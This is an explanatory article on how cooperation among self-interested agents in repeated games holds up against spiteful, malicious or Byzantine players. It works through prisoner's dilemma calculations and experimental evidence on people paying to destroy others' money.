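# Cooperation Among Self-Interested Agents When Some Are Spiteful or Malicious

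## What do results about trust and reciprocity assume about the agents?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends partly on what the others choose. The participants, called players or agents, may be people, firms, animals or computer programs. Most of the theory deals with self-interested agents, which care only about their own payoff. Well-known results show how such agents can still cooperate as long as they expect to keep meeting. Each agent cooperates because the others would stop cooperating if it didn't.

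Real populations also include people who will accept a loss to see somebody else lose, and attackers who do not care what they lose by attacking. Whether cooperation survives depends on which step of the standard explanation their presence makes fail. A numerical example shows this most clearly.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and no outside authority can hold them to a promise. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

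| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives a player more in both cases, so game theorists call it dominant. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs.

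In the repeated version of the game, the same two players meet round after round, with no known last round, and each sees what the other did before. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player cares about later rounds. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point in the round after that is worth δ², and so on, so a patient player has a δ close to 1. One can also read δ as the chance that there will be a next round.

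When agents interact repeatedly, they can reciprocate, answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The most famous reciprocal strategy is tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger is a harsher strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) describe this punishment in *Reputations in Repeated Games* as "relentless mutual defection".

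Suppose a self-interested player faces grim trigger. Cooperating in every round is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The defector gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round. When δ is 0.5, the discounted losses add up to exactly 2, which cancels the gain. Defecting later is no more profitable, because the same calculation applies in every round.

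The 0.5 threshold applies to grim trigger. Sustaining cooperation with tit for tat requires somewhat more patient players, because tit for tat forgives. A player can defect once, cooperate while the other player retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. This yields 5 and then 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3, so it is unprofitable only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

### The folk theorem

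Similar reasoning applies well beyond this game. The general result uses each player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as possible to what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minmax payoff is 1, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best response to defection is to defect too.

According to the folk theorem, patient players in a repeated game can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their minmax payoff. An outcome is feasible if the players can reach it by some pattern of play, including taking turns. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) presents the classical proof. The players follow an agreed pattern, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff from then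 on. A patient player would lose more from this punishment than they could gain by departing.

The theorem also permits outcomes other than fair cooperation. Suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other defects in every fourth. Their average payoffs are 2.25 and 3.5. Both exceed 1, the payoff from mutual defection, so sufficiently patient players can sustain this unequal arrangement, and the exploited player accepts it because the alternative is worse. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible among self-interested agents, but does not predict that it will happen.

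Punishers also need a reason to punish. Under grim trigger they have one, since defecting is the best reply to someone who will defect anyway. In other games, keeping one player's payoff low may also hurt those who do it, as Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games*. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin's remedy is a punishment of limited length in which each minimizes what the other can get. With more players, they add rewards for those who carried out a punishment. These rewards work only if players' payoffs can move separately. If the punisher and the offender always receive identical payoffs, the scheme fails because nobody can hurt one without hurting the other.

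### What a threat needs in order to work

Fudenberg and Maskin attribute cooperation in repeated games to "the fear of retaliation". The threat of retaliation deters an agent only if the agent minds the loss. The calculation for grim trigger assumes that the defector prefers the 3 points a round it gets from cooperation to the 1 point it gets after retaliation. If an agent doesn't care which it gets, no value of δ is high enough to deter it from defecting. Retaliation also reduces the retaliator's payoff from 3 to 1, so an agent that enjoys the retaliator's loss may find the exchange quite attractive.

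When punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, the theory must also assume that punishers care about their payoffs, since it expects them to punish out of fear of being punished themselves or hope of a reward. An agent with other aims can therefore do damage both as an offender others can't deter and as a punisher they can't rely on.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects gets at least 1 point a round, however hostile its opponent, because the minmax payoff already assumes that the opponent does its worst. An unusual partner puts at risk the difference between that 1 point and the 3 points that mutual cooperation gives each player.

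### Five kinds of agent

Researchers in several fields, often with little contact, have modeled agents that do not fit the premise, and their terms overlap in confusing ways. The important differences between these agents are what they want and whether changing their incentives would change their behavior.

| Kind of agent | What it wants | Can incentives move it? | Main research tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
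| Self-interested | The highest payoff for itself | Yes | Economics and most of game theory |
| Spiteful | A high payoff for itself and a low one for others | Yes, though the same penalty may have less effect | Behavioral economics, auction theory, evolutionary biology |
| Malicious | Harm to others, at any cost to itself | Not by threats to its own payoff | Computer science on networks with selfish users |
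| Commitment type | Nothing; it repeats one action | No | Economic theory of reputation |
| Byzantine | Unknown, and possibly nothing | Nobody may assume so | Distributed computing |

Economists often call the self-interested agent "rational". The word is unfortunate in this context, because a spiteful agent can be just as rational. It calculates as carefully as anyone and merely has different preferences, which a simple formula expresses:

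utility = own payoff − α × the other's payoff.

An agent with spite weight α = 0 is self-interested, while one with α = 0.5 will give up as much as half a point to take one point away from the other. The second agent values a round of mutual cooperation at 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and a round of mutual defection at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so retaliation lowers its payoff by 1 per round, compared with 2 for a self-interested agent. Threats still work on it but are less effective, and cooperation requires more patience as α rises.

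*Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) uses the same formula with the sign reversed, so a negative coefficient means spite and a positive one means altruism. Unlike a fixed α, Levine's weight can also depend on the opponent, so a fairly kind person may act meanly toward someone who seems spiteful.

Behavior that looks like spite may be self-interested in the long run. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* gives two sources for it, a psychological one and the long-term benefit of having weaker competitors. A firm that bids up the price of a license so that its rival overpays may expect higher profits next year. That firm would stop once a weaker rival no longer brought it any profit, while a firm that valued its rival's loss in itself would continue.

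A malicious agent is the limiting case as α goes to infinity. *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions*, for example, uses a coefficient that runs from 0 for a self-interested bidder to 1 for a completely malicious one. If an agent puts weight s on the other's loss and 1 − s on its own gain, then α = s/(1 − s), so the midpoint of the scale corresponds to α = 1 and the upper end to an infinite α.

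In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a malicious agent defects from the start. An opponent using grim trigger then defects in every later round, so both get 1 point a round, which the malicious agent counts as a success. Its behavior still depends on the game, because it chooses whichever action does the most harm. If betrayal hurts more once trust has built up, it would have a reason to cooperate for a while first. A designer who cannot deter such an agent can still work out its most harmful attack and limit the damage. In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) brought malicious players into the study of networks with selfish users and introduced the price of malice, which measures how much worse the system performs because of them.

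Commitment types carry out a fixed strategy without calculating. Mailath and Samuelson say they "do not have payoffs", unlike "payoff types", which maximize something. A simple commitment type, also called an action type, always takes the same action, such as defecting. Many economists use "commitment type" and its synonym "behavioral type" more broadly, to also cover agents with more elaborate fixed plans, such as tit for tat. Mailath and Samuelson concede that the distinction between commitment and payoff types is not sharp, since one can always invent a payoff function that gives an agent 1 point for its fixed action and 0 for anything else. Even then, no reward or penalty within the original game would make the agent act differently.

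A commitment type ignores incentives, but it need not be harmful, and the possibility of one can make a self-interested agent behave better. In Mailath and Samuelson's main example, a firm chooses whether to put high or low effort into its product and faces a new customer in each period. If customers think there is even a small chance that the firm is a type that always makes a high effort, a patient self-interested firm can profit by imitating that type until customers believe it is one.

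The Byzantine agent comes from computer network engineering, where participating machines are called nodes. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) defines Byzantine nodes as ones that may depart from the protocol in any way and for any reason. A node may have crashed, an intruder may control it, or its owner may value the harm it does. Computer scientists sometimes use "malicious" and "Byzantine" interchangeably, as Moscibroda and colleagues do. But an analyst can deduce a malicious agent's behavior from its known aim, and can assume nothing about how a Byzantine agent will behave, so a guarantee has to hold for every possible behavior, including the most harmful.

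In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, self-interested, spiteful and malicious agents all defect, and so does a commitment type whose fixed action is defection, so an observer can't tell them apart from that round. They can be distinguished only when their response to future consequences affects what they do.

### Why a theorem about one kind may fail for another

Levine correctly remarks that spite requires no new game theory, because the ordinary tools apply once the payoffs include it. But the results that economists have derived with those tools for self-interested agents do not necessarily hold for spiteful ones. Second-price auctions are an example. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A self-interested bidder can do no better than to bid exactly what the object is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it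 wins but not the price it pays if it does.

A losing bid, however, may set the price the winner pays, and a spiteful bidder cares about that price. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, consider two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One bids its true value, and the other has α = 1. The spiteful bidder's best bid is (v + 1)/2, where v is its own value, so with a value of 0.4 it should bid 0.7. It will sometimes win at a price above 0.4 and take a loss, but the satisfaction of making the rival pay more on other occasions outweighs that loss. The standard advice to bid one's true value fails as soon as α is above zero.

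A result that holds for purely self-interested agents and for completely malicious ones can still fail for agents in between. Revenue equivalence is the result that, under standard conditions, first-price and second-price auctions earn the seller the same amount on average. In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2005) found that it holds only when all bidders are self-interested or all are completely malicious.

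The effect of commitment types depends largely on which action or plan they follow and on how many players there are. If two self-interested players know which round of the prisoner's dilemma will be the last, they defect in that round, so they also defect in the round before it, and so on back to the first. In 1982 Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson proved that a small chance of facing a partner who can only play tit for tat restores cooperation in all but a few rounds. Weinstein and Yildiz (2014) note in *Reputation Without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games* that types that always take the same action have no such effect in that game. By contrast, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that players who always defect can make the folk theorem fail in large anonymous groups.

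Planning only for Byzantine agents is not enough, even though their possible behavior includes that of all the others. Aiyer and colleagues explain that protocols that tolerate Byzantine nodes need a limit on how many there are, and no such limit is believable where every participant might gain by cheating. They add that a system designed only for selfish users may break down when a single node is faulty.

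## How often do people pay to harm others, and why?

Whether spite threatens cooperation depends on how many people are spiteful and how strong their spite is. Ordinary vandalism is poor evidence of this, because the vandal may be settling a score or impressing friends. Since about 2000, experimental economists have run games in which a player can destroy a stranger's money without gaining any money from doing so.

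### The joy-of-destruction game

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) introduced the joy-of-destruction game in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*. Forty students at Tilburg University played it in anonymous pairs that stayed together for eight or ten rounds. In each round, students first earned money by filling in one, two or three questionnaires about magazine advertisements. The number was random, so partners could expect to earn the same on average. Both partners could then destroy up to 80 cents of the other's money, at no cost or gain to themselves. The questionnaires took up most of the time, which gave the students less reason to suspect that the experiment was about destruction.

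In the open version, students saw afterwards how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, each student could also lose up to €1.60 at random, and students saw only their total loss. Someone who had lost 50 cents couldn't tell whether their partner was responsible, but a loss above €1.60 meant that the partner had destroyed some of the money.

Students destroyed another player's money in 8.5% of decisions when the destruction was open and in 39.4% when it was hidden. Open destruction soon declined, then rose sharply in the last round, when the victim could no longer retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that these students had been restrained by fear of retaliation rather than by kindness.

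The design removes the usual reasons for hurting someone. Students earn no money by doing it, and in the first round their partners have done nothing to deserve punishment. In the hidden version, students who had just suffered large losses destroyed no more than others. Inequality does not explain the result either, since students with only one questionnaire were probably poorer than their partners but not noticeably more destructive.

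A self-interested player (α = 0) is indifferent to the partner's earnings and might destroy them on a whim if doing so is free, so free destruction does not prove spite. Charging for destruction removes this ambiguity. A player with spite weight α who pays c to destroy d of the partner's money gains αd in satisfaction, so destruction is worthwhile only when α is greater than c/d.

Abbink and Herrmann (2009) added such a price in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*. According to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review by Jeon and Mago (2026), destroying five units cost the destroyer one, so a player needed an α above 0.2 to find it worthwhile. The share of players who destroyed money was 10% in the open version and 25.8% when chance might have destroyed the money anyway. Retaliation can't explain the difference because each pair played only once, so some players apparently wanted to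 do harm without anyone knowing.

### Ninety-five studies together

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*. When players could reduce someone else's income with no prospect of earning money by it, they did so in about 30% of cases. On average they destroyed about 20% of the maximum they could. The rates differed greatly between games.

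| Game | What players can do | Share of decisions that were destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Vendettas | Take turns stealing from each other, at a cost | 60% |
| Contests | Sabotage a rival's work or underreport it | 48% |
| Coordination games | Disable a partner, or gang up on one group member | 39% |
| Joy of destruction | Destroy the money of a partner with an equal endowment | 34% |
| Allocation games | Choose an outcome that leaves the other person with less | 25% |
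| Money burning | Destroy another's money, often when endowments are unequal | 23% |
| Social dilemmas with counter-punishment | Fine others after a joint task, and fine them back | 14% |

The 30% is a share of opportunities, so it doesn't mean that 30% of people are spiteful. It also depends on which games experimenters ran, and Karakostas and colleagues recommend looking at the figures for each game. The table omits second-price auctions because people overbid in them for many reasons, including the mistaken belief that overbidding improves their chances of winning at little cost. Karakostas and colleagues saw no reliable way to separate those bidders from spiteful ones.

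Price had a modest effect. In joy-of-destruction and money-burning games, players destroyed about 6 percentage points less often when destruction cost them something, but they did not destroy smaller amounts. Across all games, Karakostas and colleagues found no effect of price. Their measure is crude because it records only whether destruction had a price, not how high it was. In the original money-burning experiment, *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Zizzo and Oswald varied the price. Most of their participants burned some of the others' money, and a 10% rise in the price usually reduced burning by less than 10%.

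Destruction was about 15 percentage points lower when bystanders could see who was responsible, although this estimate comes from only four experimental treatments and is statistically weak. Whether the victim could see who was responsible made no reliable difference, which is hard to reconcile with the large gaps between the open and hidden versions of the joy-of-destruction game. Direct comparisons of those versions are probably better evidence, because each holds the rest of the game nearly fixed, while the pooled studies differ in many ways. Karakostas and colleagues also found no last-round jump in destruction in the 16 papers with round-by-round data, which casts doubt on Abbink and Sadrieh's finding of one.

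Field experiments produced destructive choices about 15 percentage points more often than laboratory experiments did, and participants in online experiments destroyed larger amounts, so the laboratory does not appear to exaggerate nastiness. Published studies reported somewhat less destruction than unpublished ones, the opposite of what we would expect if journals preferred shocking results.

### Fear and retaliation

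Abbink and Sadrieh acknowledge that their students may have been retaliating in advance against a partner they expected to be nasty. When both players choose once and at the same time, such retaliation protects nobody because it can't affect the partner's choice. It can still feel justified, and it is consistent with Levine's model, in which people treat an opponent worse if the opponent seems spiteful.

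Abbink and Herrmann asked players what they expected their partner to do. Jeon and Mago report that 56.3% of those who destroyed in the hidden version, and 85.7% in the open version, expected their partner to do the same. Excluding them leaves about 11% of all players in the hidden version, and between 1% and 2% in the open version, who attacked someone they didn't expect to harm them. This may undercount spiteful players, because they may also expect spite from others.

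Expectations also predicted attacks outside the laboratory. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) had livestock herders in southern Namibia play the game. In areas with poor grazing, 40% paid to destroy another player's money, compared with 23.3% in better areas. In the poor areas, 93% of the herders who expected an attack carried one out themselves, but so did 22% of those who expected none. In the better areas, the figures were 69% and 7%.

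A cleaner method is to tell players what the partner has done. *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) did this with 795 Slovak students, who each received €10 and could pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of a stranger's money, which is worthwhile for anyone with an α above 0.1. Each student made three decisions: one if the partner destroyed, one if the partner did not, and one without knowing. When deciding alone, only 4% destroyed the money of a partner who had spared theirs. The average over all three decisions was 20%, so the other two must have averaged about 28%. Among these students, retaliation and uncertainty about the partner account for far more destruction than unprovoked spite does.

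Some experimenters have also taken away the partner's ability to do harm. Jeon and Mago collect the results, in which rates of harm range from zero to about 15%. In first-strike experiments, where a player can disable the other to be safe, one team found no attacks on a harmless partner and another found 4%. Kessler, Ruiz-Martos and Skuse (2012) found that 15.5% of players used a one-sided right to destroy. Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago (2026) found about 11% in an online experiment with more than 400 Americans.

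Jeon and Mago take the higher figures as a sign that some people enjoy destruction for its own sake. But destruction was free in their experiment, so some of that 11% may have been indifferent rather than spiteful. Bauer and colleagues compared free and costly destruction of a passive stranger's money. They found that 5.1% of people destroyed money when it was free, and 3.3% did when destroying €1 cost them 20 cents.

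### Envy and unfair treatment

An envious person wants to close the gap with someone better off and should stop once it has closed, while a spiteful person would keep doing harm. Zizzo and Oswald created such gaps in their money-burning experiment by giving some participants an undeserved bonus. Those who had fallen behind through no fault of their own burned the most money.

Envy has less support as an explanation across the whole literature. Karakostas and colleagues expected players whom the experimenter had put at a disadvantage to destroy more, but found that they did so slightly less often, if there was any difference. How people got their money seems to matter more than how much they have. Players destroyed about 9 percentage points less often when everyone had the same chance to earn. Grosch and Rau (2020) found that workers who went unpaid under a discriminatory rule destroyed the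 earnings of coworkers who had no say in the rule. Niszczota and Grützner (2025) found that people would pay to reduce the earnings of others who had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do a task for them.

Aversion to inequality can't explain why someone would destroy half of an equal partner's money, because that creates a gap. A wish to be ahead can, and Abbink and Sadrieh concede that it may have played a part. In a game between two people, this wish amounts to the same thing as spite. Suppose a player values own payoff plus k times the lead over the other:

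own + k × (own − other) = (1 + k) × own − k × other.

Dividing by 1 + k gives the formula for a spiteful agent with α = k/(1 + k). Someone who cares as much about the lead as about the money (k = 1) therefore behaves exactly like someone with an α of 0.5. Threats and rewards within the game would affect both in the same way, even if their motives differ.

### Boredom, confusion and the choice on offer

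A player whose only decision is whether to destroy money may do so just to have something to do. Karakostas and colleagues accept that this could inflate the rates of destruction in the simplest games. Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer (2022) gave players a second activity alongside the game and saw significantly less destruction. When they described the money as the group's common property, destruction fell almost to zero. Boredom can't fully explain the destruction, however, since Abbink and Sadrieh's students destroyed money even though they had plenty of questionnaires to fill in.

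Some people may simply like to affect others, whether by helping or harming them. Of the Namibian herders who harmed others in one game, 16% also gave more than the median amount to a common fund in another. This is hard to explain with any model in which a person is always either kind or spiteful.

Confusion seems to explain only a small part of why people pay to harm others. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment with students, 95% answered every comprehension question about the game correctly, and excluding the rest hardly changed the results.

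The options players have and whom they face may matter much more. Bauer and colleagues ran two experiments with large samples of Slovak adults, who could pay 20 cents to destroy €1 of a partner's money. In the first, the partner had the same option but had chosen not to use it, and 13% of those deciding alone destroyed the money anyway. In the second, the partner was a passive stranger, and participants could also pay 20 cents to give that person an extra €1. This time 3.3% destroyed and 14.7% gave. Bauer and colleagues warn that the standard game, which only lets people do harm or nothing, may make them seem nastier than they are.

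It is hard to say which change was responsible. In a further test with 808 people and a passive partner, 4% destroyed when they had no kind option and 3.2% when they had one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The partner's passivity may therefore matter more than the kind option. The procedure in the first adult experiment may also have increased destruction. People had to state a choice for each thing the partner might do, and Karakostas and colleagues found that studies using this procedure, known as the strategy method, tend to report more destruction.

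### Acting under cover of a group

Bauer and colleagues mainly tested whether people become nastier in groups. In one condition, each student decided on behalf of three anonymous people. A random draw picked one member's decision for the whole group, and nobody would learn whose it was. The share who destroyed the money of a partner who had spared theirs rose from 4% to 13%. It was 7% when the members sat together and could see one another's choices, and 2% when they talked for up to four minutes and decided jointly.

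The adults showed the same pattern. Group cover raised destruction from 13% to 21% in the first adult experiment and from 3.3% to 5.2% in the second, although the second increase is only borderline significant.

The students were probably not trying to please their groups. Under cover, 46% believed that neither of the other members would destroy anything, and 7% believed that both would. The cause also does not seem to be that people in groups have a stronger urge to do something. Bauer and colleagues let the adults in their first experiment change the color of a smiley face, which affected nobody's money, and those in the group condition did so no more often than the others. The researchers conclude that sharing responsibility weakens people's scruples.

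We can account for this by adding a term m for moral reluctance to the earlier condition, so that a person destroys only if αd is greater than c + m. When people can attribute the harm to a group or to bad luck, m falls but α stays the same. The number of people who act spitefully therefore depends on how easily others can trace the act, so a count from one experiment may not hold in another setting.

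### Levine's estimate

Levine estimated in 1998 that 20% of people are spiteful, using the ultimatum game rather than a destruction game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, but real responders often turn down small shares.

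Levine used 130 proposals from the last of ten rounds in experiments that Roth and colleagues had run in four countries. About 28% of proposers demanded roughly $5 for themselves, 52% roughly $6 and 20% about $7 or more. Levine assumed three types of people, with the more spiteful demanding more, so he treated the 20% who made the highest demands as the most spiteful type. Responders rejected about a fifth of the $6 demands, which is consistent with only that type rejecting them.

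Responders also turned down about a third of the highest demands, so some of the middle type must have rejected them too. Rejecting a $7 demand costs the responder $3 and the proposer $7, which is worthwhile if the responder's spite weight, α, is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. But people who always had a spite weight that high would have demanded $7 rather than $6 as proposers. Levine therefore modeled spite toward an opponent as a weighted average of a person's own disposition and the opponent's apparent one. Levine somewhat arbitrarily chose a basic α of 0.9 for the spiteful type and 0.22 for the middle type, from the middle of the range that fits the data. With these values, nearly three quarters of the population would be at least mildly spiteful.

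Rotemberg doubts this in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* (2006). He calculates that 20% of such people would pay over 95 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and argues that this would lead to vandalism on a massive scale. The 95 cents looks too high, because Levine's formula gives about 69 cents when the stranger has an average disposition. Even so, the destruction experiments support the objection. Levine's spiteful type would have an α above 0.5 even toward an altruist, so at least 20% of people should have paid to harm someone at the prices Bauer and colleagues charged. Among people deciding alone, 4% of the students and 13% of the adults harmed a partner who had spared them, and 3.3% harmed a passive stranger.

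Rotemberg proposes instead that most people are mildly kind until somebody treats them with too little consideration, at which point they become angry and want to hurt that person. On this account, responders reject a demand for $7 out of anger, and we can infer little from the rejection about how they would treat a stranger who had done nothing. Rotemberg cites an experiment by Blount (1995), in which responders reacted differently when a computer had picked the offer at random.

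More recent attempts to sort people into types have not found a spiteful type. In *The Missing Type*, Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024) found three groups in a representative sample: people who dislike inequality, altruists and selfish people. Among students, they found only altruists and selfish people. A spiteful minority of 3% or 4% may be too small to show up as a separate type in such an analysis.

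## Can reciprocity work with a partner who is, or may be, spiteful?

Threatening to withdraw cooperation is less effective against a spiteful partner, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma we can calculate exactly how much less for each spite weight α.

### Equal cooperation with a spiteful partner

For a player with spite weight α, the four possible outcomes of a round have these values:

| Outcome | Points (spiteful player, partner) | Value to the spiteful player |
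|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 − 3α |
| Only the spiteful player defects | 5, 0 | 5 |
| Only the partner defects | 0, 5 | −5α |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 − α |

Suppose the partner is self-interested and uses grim trigger. The spiteful player does at least as well by cooperating when

(3 − 3α)/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 − α)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives 3 − 3α ≥ 5 − δ(4 + α), so the discount factor must satisfy

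δ ≥ (2 + 3α)/(4 + α).

Here, spite makes betrayal more tempting because it raises the one-time gain from 2 to 2 + 3α. It also makes retaliation milder because it cuts the loss in each later round from 2 to 2 − 2α. With α = 0.5, a player gains 3.5 once and then loses only 1 a round.

Tit for tat again requires more patience because it forgives. Here δ must be at least (2 + 3α)/(3 + 2α), which is stricter for any α below 1.

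| Spite weight α | Lowest δ with grim trigger | Lowest δ with tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under grim trigger, a self-interested player needs to expect a relationship of at least two rounds on average to cooperate. A player with α = 0.5 needs 4.5 rounds, and one with α = 0.9 needs more than 24. At α = 1 no relationship is long enough, because the player cares only about the difference between the two scores, and a tie at 3 points each is worth no more than a tie at 1 point each. Above α = 1, the player prefers mutual defection and would refuse mutual cooperation even if neither side could cheat.

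Few people will pay 20 cents to destroy a stranger's euro, which suggests that α is below 0.2 for most people. Reciprocity with such people needs only a little more patience than the standard theory requires. Levine's spiteful type, with a basic α of 0.9, would be much harder to cooperate with.

### Paying a spiteful partner to cooperate

Equal cooperation ends at α = 1, but unequal cooperation is possible above it. If a player with α = 2 defects in every second round while its partner always cooperates, the spiteful player averages 4 points and the partner 1.5. The spiteful player values this at 4 − 3 = 1 a round, compared with 1 − 2 = −1 for mutual defection. The partner also does better than under mutual defection, which would give it 1 point. If both players respond to any departure from the pattern by defecting from then on, the spiteful player follows the pattern when δ is at least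 0.76. The ordinary partner needs a δ of about 0.85, because it must resist defecting in the rounds when both are supposed to cooperate.

How good can the ordinary partner's terms be? Let the spiteful player defect in a fraction t of the rounds while the partner always cooperates. The averages are 3 + 2t for the spiteful player and 3 − 3t for the partner, and the spiteful player accepts if

3 + 2t − α(3 − 3t) ≥ 1 − α,

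which means that t must be at least (2α − 2)/(3α + 2) when α is 1 or more. The partner's average gain over mutual defection is 2 − 3t, so it can be at most

10/(3α + 2).

No other pattern of play gives the partner more. At α = 2 the partner can gain at most 1.25 points a round, and must let the spiteful player defect in at least one round out of four. At α = 10 the maximum gain is about 0.31 points, and the spiteful player must be able to defect in at least nine rounds out of sixteen. These terms give the spiteful player no more than mutual defection would, so a deal it strictly prefers has to be slightly worse for the partner. Terms near the limit also hold only if both players are very patient.

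Cooperation can therefore survive any finite amount of spite, in the sense that both players prefer some arrangement to mutual defection. But the spiteful player's partner does poorly under this arrangement. A self-interested player would also like to defect in every fourth round without retaliation, so if people give better terms to anyone who seems spiteful, self-interested players have a reason to pretend to be spiteful.

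A purely malicious player will not accept any arrangement that gives its partner more than 1 point a round. The partner can guarantee itself 1 point a round by always defecting, so the two have nothing to bargain over.

### How much a reciprocator can lose

A partner who can't be deterred or won over with rewards may still do little damage. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat gets 0 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is one point less in total than if it had defected from the start.

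A cleverer opponent can't increase this loss by repeating the betrayal. To betray tit for tat again, the opponent must first restore its cooperation by cooperating in a round when tit for tat defects, which gives tit for tat 5 points. However the opponent plays, tit for tat's total score is never more than 1 point below the number of rounds played.

A self-interested player should try cooperating even with a partner who will probably never reciprocate, because the possible loss is small. Suppose that with probability q the partner always defects, and that otherwise it plays grim trigger. With δ = 0.9, cooperating from the start earns 30 points against grim trigger, and defecting earns 14. Against a constant defector, cooperating first loses 1 point. Trying cooperation is therefore worthwhile if 16(1 − q) > q, or q < 16/17 (about 94%).

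This result depends heavily on the payoffs. If the first betrayal cost the trusting player L points instead of 1, the acceptable risk would be 16/(16 + L), or 62% for a loss of 10 points and 14% for a loss of 100.

In some games, even refusing to cooperate gives no protection. Suppose a player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma can also give up 1 point to destroy 10 of the other player's points. A malicious player will do this in every round, which leaves the other with −9 at best, so the minmax payoff falls from 1 to −9. A tit-for-tat player can destroy points in return, but that won't deter a malicious player. A merely spiteful player with α above 0.1 values the other's loss of 10 points more than it minds its own loss of 1, so its threats are believable. It can demand very unequal terms from a partner who would otherwise face −9 a round.

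Some destructive moves also disarm the victim, who then cannot retaliate in a later round. A player who fears such a move can be safe only by making it first, which is dangerous even between two people who wish each other no harm.

### When suspicion is enough

Suppose two strangers each have 10 points and choose once, at the same time, whether to wait or strike. A player who waits keeps the 10 points if the other waits and gets 0 if the other strikes. A player who strikes gets 10 minus a personal loss, whatever the other does. This loss may include money, effort or a bad conscience. Among ordinary players, it is spread evenly between 2 and 10, and each player knows only their own. A share ε of the population always strikes. This group could include commitment types, malicious players, and spiteful players whose α is greater than their loss divided by 10.

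If a player expects the other to strike with probability p, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) and striking is worth 10 − c, where c is the player's cost. An ordinary player therefore strikes when c is less than 10p.

If all ordinary players wait, p equals ε. The ordinary player most tempted to strike has a cost of 2 and waits as long as 10ε is no more than 2. Peace among the ordinary players is therefore an equilibrium when ε is below 20%.

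Now let ε be 25%. Ordinary players with costs below 2.5 strike, which is one in sixteen of them. The chance of meeting a striker rises to about 30%, so players with costs up to almost 3 strike as well. That raises the chance to 34%, and so on. The process has no stopping point. If everyone with a cost below c strikes, then

p = ε + (1 − ε)(c − 2)/8,

and the player whose cost is exactly c keeps waiting only if p is no greater than c/10. The gap between p and c/10 is ε − 0.2 when c is 2, and it shrinks in a straight line to zero when c is 10. If ε is above 0.2, the gap is positive all the way, so there is always another player who wants to join in. Everyone ends up striking.

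At the threshold, a small rise in the share of aggressors, ε, causes a disproportionately large loss. When ε is 19% and ordinary players all wait, they average 8.1 points. When ε is 21%, they all strike and average 4, because a strike uses up 6 points on average. If they had all kept waiting, they would have averaged 7.9. Nearly all the loss comes from ordinary players striking as a precaution, partly against the aggressors and partly against one another.

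Universal striking is an equilibrium even when there are no aggressive types (ε is zero), because a player who is certain of attack does best to strike. Once there are enough aggressive types, peace is no longer an equilibrium.

### Arms races from rare aggressors

The example simplifies the model in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004). Two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each would prefer that neither build, but would rather build than be the only one without them. A state that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d, and one that arms alone gains a small advantage μ. Each state knows only its own cost of arming, which lies anywhere between zero and some maximum below d. States with costs below μ want to arm whatever the other does.

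Baliga and Sjöström prove that the outcome depends on how costs are distributed. Let F(c) be the share of types with a cost of at most c. If F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, which they call the multiplier condition, there is only one equilibrium, and in it every type arms. This holds however rare the aggressive types are, as long as μ is above zero. If the condition fails at some cost, then for a small enough μ there is also an equilibrium in which some types stay unarmed.

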